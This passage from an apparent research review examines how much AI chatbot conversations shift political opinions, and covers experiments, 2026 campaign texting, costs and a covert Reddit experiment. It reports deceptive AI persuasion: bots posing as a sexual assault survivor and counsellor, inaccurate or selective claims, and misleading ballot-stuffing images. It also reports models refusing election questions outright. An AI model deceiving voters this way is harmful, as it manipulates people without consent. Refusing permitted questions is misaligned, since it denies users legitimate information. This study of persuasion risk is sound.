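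*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also attributes the conflicting findings to differences in how researchers applied personalization. It mentions three political experiments in which personalization ranked as a chatbot's most effective strategy. That ranking came from an after-the-fact analysis, so the conversations with more personalization may have differed in other ways too.

Chatbots that remember their users could eventually hold far more information about a person than any voter file. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested personalized chatbots at Google DeepMind, though with relationship advice rather than politics. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations, one that had a profile of them from a long survey, or one that had no personal information. Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but it did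 not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a task about new uses for a household object.

After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The version with memory had no history to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalize probably caused this. People who had used the version with memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions, but this was the only hint of greater influence and one of many exploratory comparisons. Five days is also short compared with the months of history a regular user builds up, and the chatbot was not trying to change anyone's mind.

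Even a small gain could be worthwhile if it costs almost nothing. Teeny tells Kellogg Insight that AI has allowed "the industrialization of influence". At the cost per vote that Hewitt and colleagues assume, making a $1 million television campaign 5% more effective would gain about 250 votes.

Wrong data could easily cancel out the gain from tailoring. Suppose correct tailoring adds 0.43 points, as in the *Science* study, and tailoring to the wrong person makes a message 3.1 points less persuasive than a generic one, as in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment. A campaign would then need the right profile for about 88% of voters to break even. The real threshold is probably lower, because every attribute in the experiment's incorrect profiles was wrong, while a real voter file is more likely to have one or two errors per person.

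## How far do conversations with a model change political opinions, and why?

In experiments, a conversation of a few minutes with a language model moves opinions on policy issues by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, but shifts preferences between two famous presidential candidates by only one or two points. About a third of the change seems to remain a month later, though the evidence is better for issues than for candidates. Models that aren't allowed to use facts lose most of their persuasiveness, but telling a model to use more facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

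### Opinions on issues

Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest study in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once, and tested 19 models on 707 political positions balanced between left and right. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements of a position, exchanged typed messages with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

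Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on average across everything they tried, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. They estimated that a campaign combining the most persuasive model, instructions, personalization and training could move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who initially disagreed. They chose the best combinations using one part of the data and measured the effect in another, so chance results did not inflate the estimate.

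*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, tested newer models on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. It covered seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, but only two policies: raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. In August the chatbots argued for the lower fees and against the higher wage. The share of people who held the position the chatbot argued for was 20.3 percentage points higher than in a placebo group on tuition, and 13.6 points higher on the minimum wage.

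These figures are larger than the British ones, but they measure something different. Chen, Kalla and Le asked for opinions on a five-point scale and counted how many people expressed any support. If one person in five moves one step, from neutral to mild support, and nobody else moves, the share of supporters rises by 20 percentage points, while average opinion rises by only 5 points on a 100-point scale.

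### Choosing between candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and before a Massachusetts vote on legalizing psychedelic drugs. In the American election study, 2,306 people chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a president and explained why. A model with web search then argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, chosen at random, over three rounds of messages. The Canadian study had 1,530 participants, the Polish one 2,118 and the Massachusetts one 501.

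| Vote | Groups compared | Difference in average opinion, 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Pro-Trump and pro-Harris model | 2.9 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pro-Poilievre and pro-Carney model | 10.0 |
| Poland, 2025 | Pro-Nawrocki and pro-Trzaskowski model | 9.9 |
| Massachusetts, people without a strong view | Model arguing for yes and for no | 22.7 |
| Massachusetts, strong opponents | Model arguing for yes and a control conversation | 14.8 |
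| Massachusetts, strong supporters | Model arguing for no and a control conversation | 5.6 |

The three election studies had no control group, so their figures measure the gap between people who talked to opposing models. If the two models in a country were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the gap, or about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland. The Polish data fit this, with the pro-Nawrocki model moving people 5.2 points towards him. Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that an American conversation raised support for the favoured candidate by 2 to 3 points. That is about the size of the effect on people who started on the other side, but roughly double the average for all voters. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9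 points and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 1.5.

Chatbots can be compared only roughly with advertisements. After the conversations, the share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points in the group that talked to the pro-Harris model, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points in the group that talked to the pro-Trump model. The average presidential advertisement in Hewitt and colleagues' archive moved vote choice by 0.8 points in 2020. By this comparison, a conversation moves vote choice two to three times as much as an advertisement, but it also takes several minutes of a voter's attention. David Rand, a senior author of both the American and the British studies, told Scientific American that the American shift is "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from advertising.

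Rand also told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Star's *Studies* (2025), that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched their vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. The Canadian figure is again close to the gap between opposing models. Within each group whose model was free to use facts, support rose less, by about 5 points for Mark Carney and 7 points for Pierre Poilievre.

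Americans probably moved less because they already knew so much about the candidates. One referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025) pointed out in a published report that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics, and that opinions of Trump are famously strong. Few people in Massachusetts probably held such firm views on psychedelics, and the shifts there were much larger. The gap between the American groups was also larger when they discussed policy (about 3.8 points) than when they discussed a candidate's character (about 1.9).

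The American conversations also affected people's stated likelihood of voting, which ended up about 2 points higher among supporters who talked to a model on their own side than among supporters who talked to the opposing model. Most of the gain was among those who had not already been certain to vote. The Canadian conversations had no significant overall effect on stated likelihood of voting.

The American participants may have been easier to persuade because they did not know the model's purpose. According to the study's description of its methods, the researchers told them the AI was neutral and explained its real purpose only afterwards, although a press release on Nature Asia (2025) states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing persuasive intent made the chatbot less persuasive, so a campaign that disclosed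 its chatbot's purpose might achieve less.

### Less accurate arguments for the right

Models made less accurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates. Lin and colleagues had a web-connected Perplexity model score the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump model averaged 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris model. When the models were free to use facts, the right-wing candidate's model scored about 2 points lower in Canada and 6 points lower in Poland. On psychedelics, which involved no candidates, the two sides were equally accurate. Twelve other models showed the same pattern as in the American experiment when the researchers had them reply to a sample of participants' opening statements, so the American gap did not come from one faulty model.

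To check the scorer, Lin and colleagues compared its ratings of 207 news articles with those of professional fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.79. They also showed 80 of its verdicts on the chatbots' statements to a group of Democrats and Republicans, and on average the group agreed with each verdict. But the scores measure bias as well as falsehood. A pro-Trump message about school choice received 20 out of 100, partly because it left out criticisms of vouchers, and a message praising Harris's transparency received 0 for being subjective and biased. The 22.5-point gap therefore doesn't measure a difference in the number of false statements.

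### How long does the change last?

In the British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In their study of the American election, Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month after the conversation. They received replies from 84% and estimated that 34% of the change in candidate preference had lasted.

That American estimate is weaker than it looks, because survey answers vary by chance even when opinions don't. Lin and colleagues calculated it by testing whether the people who moved most during the conversation were also furthest from their starting point a month later. Suppose someone's true position is 62, and they happen to answer 60 before the conversation and 64 after it. A month later their answer will on average be 62, so the method would count half of the 4-point change as lasting, although the person never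 changed their mind. Adjusting for people's first answers, as the researchers did, doesn't solve this, because those answers contain chance errors too.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids the problem. By that measure, 26% of the original gap remained, but with 1,936 people that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The share intending to vote for Harris was still 3 points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Harris model, but there was no lasting difference in the share intending to vote for Trump. So a lasting effect on candidate preference is plausible but unproven.

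### Conversation, or just more text?

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the model. With GPT-4.5, reading a message moved opinion by 6.9 points and having a conversation moved it by 10.5, or 52% more. With GPT-4o, conversation moved opinion 41% more than a message did. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, but their experiments were too small to reliably detect a gain of this size. A 41% gain over their messages' effect would be only about 1.2 points.

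It is less clear that the back-and-forth itself persuades people. In Chen, Kalla and Le's August experiment, the chatbot wrote 614 words in a typical conversation and the participant wrote 68. If the British conversations were about that long, people who talked to a model read about three times as much argument as those who read the static message. Neither study included a static text as long as a conversation, which researchers would need to separate the effect of the back-and-forth from the effect of reading more argument.

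The comparison with campaign videos has the same weakness. On immigration, the four models in the August experiment raised support by 20.3 points on average, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The weakest model, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8. But the video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, or perhaps 150 spoken words. A seven-turn chat is several times longer, lets people raise their own objections, and makes them read and type rather than watch. The result shows that a campaign can achieve more with a chatbot than with a short video if people are willing to spend the time, but it doesn't show that a model argues better than a person.

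The minimum wage comparison is even less reliable. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen, Kalla and Le borrowed a figure from an earlier study, in which a similar video had moved opinion by 9.7 points. They then reweighted that study's participants to resemble their own, which reduced the figure to 5.9 points. That is a large correction for two samples that differed only slightly. The models moved opinion by 13.6 points, more than either figure, but how much more depends on which figure is right.

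*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offers a fairer comparison, because both the experts and the AI had to persuade people by typing. The AI was still more persuasive. Much of its advantage was associated with the number of fact-checkable claims it made, and human experts who made more claims tended to be more persuasive too. When the researchers placed constraints on the AI, participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, while their ratings of qualities such as empathy barely changed. Most of the AI's advantage may come from being able to recall and type facts much faster than any person.

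### Which models are most persuasive?

Larger models are slightly more persuasive in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the amount of computing used to train a model. Across all models, ten times as much computing added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, it added 1.83 points.

The earlier study of static messages found a similar effect, although it measured model size in parameters and put the gain from a tenfold increase at 2.9 points. Because training computation grows with both parameters and text, training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes about a hundred times the computing. The British results imply that this adds 3.2 points.

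Among commercial models, which their developers have post-trained in different and undisclosed ways, size hardly predicted persuasiveness. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), both probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it also moved opinion 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version. The two versions were thought to be the same size, so post-training alone probably made more difference than a hundredfold increase in computing would. This matters for forecasting because an update can change a model's persuasiveness without any announcement that the model has grown.

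Chen, Kalla and Le also found that Anthropic's Claude had the largest average effect in both of their experiments and xAI's Grok generally the smallest. In November each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, and the effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The gaps between adjacent models in that list are well within the margin of error.

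They conclude that recent advances in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their data give only modest support for this, because the two experiments differed in design. Grok 4 took part in both, however, so the other models can be compared against it. On the minimum wage, the other three companies' models beat Grok by an average of 1.2 points in August. In November, when all three companies had newer models in the test, the average lead was 4.2 points. The newer models may well be more persuasive, but a change of 3 points could also be due to chance.

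In both American studies, models were more persuasive when they argued for the left. In November the chatbots moved people by 17 to 26 points towards the liberal position on the two policies and by 8 to 12 points towards the conservative one. Conservatives heard the liberal case and liberals heard the conservative one, so the conservatives in the sample may simply have been easier to move. The pattern didn't hold in Canada, where the Conservative candidate gained at least as much from the conversations as the Liberal.

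### Do facts do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the greater persuasiveness of some models and methods to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They randomly assigned the models instructions covering eight strategies. One strategy was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Others included storytelling, moral reframing (basing the argument on values the listener already holds) and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about people's experiences and listens without judging. A basic prompt contained only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

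The information prompt worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Storytelling was less effective than information, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Human canvassers have changed minds with some of these techniques, so they may work less well when an AI uses them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may find an AI's empathy less convincing than a person's.

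The researchers then had GPT-4o count the claims in the conversations, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by 0.30 points for each extra claim. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. The most persuasive combinations produced 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average. At 0.30 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which those combinations beat the average.

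The researchers did not randomize the number of claims, so the claims may not be what changed people's minds. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model write longer, sound more confident or stay closer to the subject, and any of those could change minds instead. The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, but with so few strategies the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. The number of claims also doesn't explain one result well. Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive replies made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive while adding only 1.15 claims. At 0.30 points each, those claims explain about a third of a point, so the reward model must have been selecting mostly for something else.

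Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by telling some of their Canadian and Polish models to persuade without facts or evidence. The gap between opposing models fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Co-author Gabriela Czarnek described the Polish result to Polskie Radio as a 78% drop. Telling the Polish models not to personalize their arguments made no significant difference.

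Chen, Kalla and Le object that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general. The transcripts give this some support. In Canada, a model barred from using facts told a participant how wonderful it was to see someone so proactive, and that voting was a chance to be part of something meaningful. In Poland, Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points away from him after talking to a fact-free model that was arguing for him. Part of that shift may be an artefact, since people near the top of a scale have little room to move up, but empty praise may also put people off.

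*Just the Facts* (2026) partly answers the objection. It tested chatbots that argued people out of conspiracy theories, and it removed other parts of their approach as well as facts. A chatbot that tried to persuade without evidence lowered belief by 3.8 points. One that supplied facts and counterarguments, but had no instruction to persuade, lowered it by 11.6 points, about as much as the unrestricted version. None of the other restrictions clearly weakened the chatbot either, so restricting a model does not necessarily make it less persuasive. However, a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, which evidence can refute. Opinions about the minimum wage also depend on values, so facts may influence them less.

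If facts persuade people, prompting a model to give more of them should make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le tested this with the same information prompt that had worked best in Britain. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who supported the position it argued for.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
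| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Averaged over all the models, the information prompt did not increase persuasion. The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be chance, but both GPT models became clearly less persuasive, and GPT-5 lost almost half its effect. This conflicts with the British study, in which two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, were most persuasive with the same prompt.

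One possible reason is that newer models already supply plenty of facts without being asked. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the British study. The topics also differed. Americans have heard the arguments about immigration and the minimum wage for years, while the 707 British positions must have included many that participants knew little about, where a single fact could be new to them. These reasons could explain why the prompt stopped helping, but not why it did harm or why it harmed only some models.

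To look for an explanation, Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for the use of ten strategies, then tested which strategies were associated with larger changes of opinion. Citing sources, evidence and numbers had no association with persuasion. Urging people to act, for example by calling their representative or signing a petition, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt. Perhaps the information prompt led GPT-5 to do less of whatever had made it persuasive.

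But these associations are weak evidence about causes, as the researchers acknowledge. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once someone agrees with it, and more likely to argue with someone who is resisting. It may also cite more statistics to people who remain unconvinced, which would hide any persuasive effect the statistics had. The rating also measured how prominent the evidence was rather than how many claims the model made, so it doesn't directly contradict the British count.

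The experiments suggest that a model needs some facts to change minds, but that adding more has uncertain returns. The results from Canada, Poland and the conspiracy study are hard to explain if facts accompany persuasion without contributing to it. The GPT results are equally hard to reconcile with a fixed gain of 0.30 points for every added claim. That figure is best read as an average for early 2025 models across a wide range of British issues, not as a rule for designing a campaign chatbot.

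Facts may also matter less for changing behaviour than for changing attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), strategies that people said taught them more also tended to change their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but learning had no significant relationship with changes in behaviour. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get people to sign a petition.

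## Do these effects carry over to real campaigns?

These effects probably carry over only in small part. Campaigns used language models widely in the 2026 US midterm elections, but they and their suppliers have released counts of texts and conversations, not of votes. Only about one in a hundred texts leads to a conversation, so even a large effect on the people who talk is tiny when averaged over everyone contacted.

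### What campaigns did in 2026

Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reports that Republican strategists used the platform Aaru to build pools of simulated voters, poll them on candidates and issues, and predict their responses to ads. They also fed polls and news stories into MiroFish, another simulator, to forecast how voters might react to events such as the end of the Iran war. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Google's Gemini for coding and data analysis, because it worked well with the committee's existing tools.

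Republicans who had used Aaru told Axios that it reproduces a local electorate well and is much faster and cheaper than a poll, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. In the Senate test, simulated voters were least accurate for some of the people campaigns most want to reach, such as independents.

Axios also reports that 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI daily. The figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a March survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC). Fewer than 100 people from each party responded, so the 15-point gap is only about twice its standard error, but the association found nearly the same gap a year earlier (44% and 28%). Consultants most often named office tasks as the most valuable use of AI, namely drafting proposals and internal documents (38%) and summarizing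 research (37%). But 80% thought it ethical to use machine learning to test and optimize digital advertisements.

The 2026 midterm results don't show whether AI helped or hurt the campaigns that used it. Republicans used AI more than Democrats and did badly. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes), won his Senate race in Texas (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without these tools. For the same reason, a supplier can't prove that its product works by pointing to a client who won.

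### Texting with voters

Campaigns' newest use of language models was texting with voters. A Republican strategist explains in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person almost always writes the first message and a model takes over if the voter replies. The campaign gives the model approved material to work from. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the model answers questions, records what voters care about and sometimes tries to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate from West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", used such a system.

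The best-documented case is the spring 2026 election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor, worked with a company called Convos to text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 of them, or 0.9%, replied. Taylor won easily, but the published figures include no comparison with similar voters who received no text, so they don't show whether the chatbot won her any votes.

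Vector Political, another texting company, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in the first part of 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about 1% of the number of texts. The company also said that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both figures can be true if it texted many people more than once, or if many of the responses were requests to stop. It said that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts.

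Organizations that run experiments report much smaller numbers. Vote Forward, which organizes letters urging people to vote, tested two kinds of letter in an earlier race for the same court. Its *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports that one kind raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points and the other by 0.1, too little to interpret. In 2018, researchers randomly assigned about 7.1 million people to receive ordinary campaign texts or none and checked voting records. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Neither experiment involved AI or measured persuasion, but they show how little a message usually does when it has to compete for attention.

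### Why laboratory effects may shrink

Participants in experiments have agreed to take part and are paid for it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle to hold a voter's attention that long. People who volunteer may also be easier to persuade. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recruited some people through advertisements on Meta's platforms and others through Prolific, a paid survey panel. Judging by the transcripts, the Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through advertisements.

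Most experiments measure opinions within minutes, and much of the change fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans* contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. A campaign can avoid some of this loss by talking to people shortly before they vote. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, with 5,198 participants, chatbots kept 57% of their average effect on attitudes to immigration policy after five weeks. The chatbots had argued for lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Support for that policy rose by about 13 points at first, and about 5 points of that remained.

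Voters who get a text from a campaign know that it wants something from them, while participants in some experiments thought the model was neutral. Knowing that they are talking to a machine seems to matter less. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. But when Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine outreach from a campaign they disagreed with, they found one penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade. Such penalties could reduce the number of replies a campaign gets. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in the first message that they are using a virtual assistant. A co-founder of Convos says in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people talk for longer when they know they are talking to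 an AI, but he calls this evidence anecdotal.

In most experiments, nobody argues for the other side afterwards. If two campaigns have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, their effects should roughly cancel out. The technology then helps a campaign only to the extent that the campaign reaches more people than its opponent or persuades them better.

The biggest loss of effect comes from voters who never reply. Suppose a chatbot raises support for a candidate by 8 points among those who talk to it, and 2% of the people contacted do. The effect across everyone contacted is 0.02 × 8, or 0.16 points, which is 1,600 people per million. At Wisconsin's reply rate, it would be 0.07 points, or about 800 people out of 1.1 million, before any of it fades. This estimate is generous because 8 points is several times the shift that conversations produced in the 2024 presidential race, but it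 leaves out any effect of the first text on people who read it and didn't answer.

By the formula used for message tests, a campaign would need to survey about 1.5 million people per group to detect an effect as small as 0.16 points. A much better design would randomize people after they reply, giving half of them the persuasive chatbot and half a chatbot that only explains where and when to vote. Detecting an 8-point difference takes about 610 completed surveys per group. Wisconsin's 10,000 repliers would have been enough if one in eight had completed a follow-up survey. So suppliers could find out whether their product persuades people, at least if the effect is as large as in the laboratory.

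### What does it cost to persuade a voter?

Chen and colleagues tried to account for the cost of getting people's attention. In two experiments with 10,417 participants in total, conversations with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as campaign videos. They then recruited people in three ways and assumed that each conversation would produce the 5-point effect that had lasted five weeks.

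| How people came to talk to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, they estimated that YouTube video ads cost $100 per person persuaded. Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, so nearly all of the chatbot's cost was for recruitment.

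The comparison favours the chatbot because Chen and colleagues discounted the videos' effect by 99% but did not discount the chatbot's. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's survey effect would remain on YouTube, and used the lowest answer, 1%, rather than the median, 14%. Each view costs five cents, and a video that kept its full survey effect would persuade 5% of viewers, so a video that keeps a fraction *f* of that effect costs $1 / *f* per persuaded person. At 14% that is about $7, far less than any of the chatbot figures. The chatbot is cheaper only if videos keep less than about 2% of their survey effect (or 1.4%, if the campaign recruits through unpaid Meta advertisements). This is possible, since the $200 per vote that Hewitt and colleagues assume for television advertising in Senate races implies that advertisements lose most of their effect on air.

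The estimates also cover changes of mind about college fees rather than votes for a candidate. In the United States in 2024, conversations raised the share intending to vote for the favoured candidate by 1.4 to 2.1 points. At $2.39 per conversation, that is $114 to $171 per voter gained, even if the effect doesn't fade. Newer models should lower the cost. Those that Chen, Kalla and Le tested in August 2025 had about one and a half times the immediate effect on the same college fees question, which would cut the cost by a third.

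Chatbots are also harder to scale up. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot, the same rate as in Wisconsin. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to half of American adults would persuade 57,000 people. Prolific has only about 110,000 American users, so recruiting all of them would persuade 5,500.

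### The experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided both paid participants and the problem of getting people to talk. They went to r/changemyview, a forum on Reddit with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a mark called a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025 the researchers posted replies written by language models without telling anyone. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of the experiment, describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random:

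- Generic replies, for which the models saw only the post.
- Personalized replies, for which another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
- Replies from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.

For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a model chose between them in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes later. Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for other users' direct replies. The researchers claimed to have surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness".

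The result doesn't show that models would do three to six times better than people in a campaign. Everyone who posted had asked for counterarguments, and the human baseline includes casual replies as well as careful ones. In a fairer comparison, with individual users, the generic replies did better than about 96% of the forum's experts, defined as users who had already won at least 30 deltas. Some of the bots also gained unearned credibility by posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

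Giving a delta is also a public courtesy in a forum that values open minds, so deltas measure approval at least as much as lasting changes of opinion. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that were later deleted. If unconvinced posters were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rates are too high.

The experiment caused an outcry when the forum's moderators learned of it, because its subjects had never consented. The moderators also objected that the researchers had begun personalizing replies without a new ethics review, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator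 a warning. The university's ethics committee had recommended changes, but the committee's advice was not binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and that the researchers decided not to publish. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

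Users never said they suspected that an AI had written the comments, even though the forum is devoted to scrutinizing arguments. This finding may be more useful to campaigns than the success rates. A campaign or foreign government willing to hide its bots would not face a low reply rate or any penalty for disclosing them.

### Why small effects could still matter

Once a campaign has set up a chatbot, using it again costs almost nothing. The co-founder of Convos told Deseret News that voters can text its number with questions for the rest of the campaign. Chen and colleagues tested only single conversations, but they expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. However, voters' attention is limited, and repeated messages may exhaust it. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day and finds them very annoying. Apple now filters some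 political texts out of the main inbox.

People may instead start the conversation themselves. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai) reports that 15% of registered voters said in May 2026 that they planned to ask chatbots for political information. Fewer seem to have done so. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites an October Pew survey in which 8% of adults had asked a chatbot about the election. That is still about 20 million people, roughly 2,000 times as many as replied in Wisconsin. If their assistants all favoured one candidate and moved them by 2 points, the effect across all adults would be 0.16 points, as in the texting example, and no campaign would have to pay for it.

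But that would require the assistants to take sides, and most people don't ask them to. Bode and Groome describe research on conversations with Grok and ChatGPT, where users asked factual questions, such as when the election is, far more often than they asked for a judgement, such as whom to vote for. In a separate test, chatbots that answered questions about how, when and where to vote were correct about 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish.

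Small effects matter most in close races. If 0.16% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 0.32 points, because one side loses each vote that the other gains. That is enough to decide a few races in a typical election year. But those voters would have to live in districts with close races, and persuading them would have to be a cheaper way to gain votes than sending reminders to supporters who might otherwise stay home.

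### What voters and AI companies allow

Voters dislike the uses of AI that they can see, according to a survey of 1,568 likely voters by the consultants' association (Greenwood, 2026, *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*).

| Use of AI by a campaign | Unacceptable if not disclosed | Unacceptable if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
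| A voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Writing fundraising emails and texts | 51% | 46% |

Disclosure barely reduces voters' objections, so a campaign can't count on a label to make these uses acceptable. Consultants are less concerned. In a separate survey, only 40% of them called it unethical to create disclosed AI audio of a candidate reading a real quotation the candidate had given to a newspaper. That case is milder than the one voters judged, but the result suggests that the people who choose these tools may underestimate how much voters object to them.

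AI companies' safeguards were uneven. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) reports that when researchers asked chatbots for misleading election images before the midterms, several produced realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Yet in the test of voting information that Bode and Groome describe, some models refused to answer election questions at all.

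Rules about fake images also don't cover a chatbot that argues for a candidate with false or selective claims, and voters may not notice such claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt it had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. So a campaign loses little by letting its chatbot make things up, unless the company that supplies the model, a regulator or an opponent checks what it tells voters. Private text messages are harder to check than television advertisements, which everyone can watch.

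## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for human approval?

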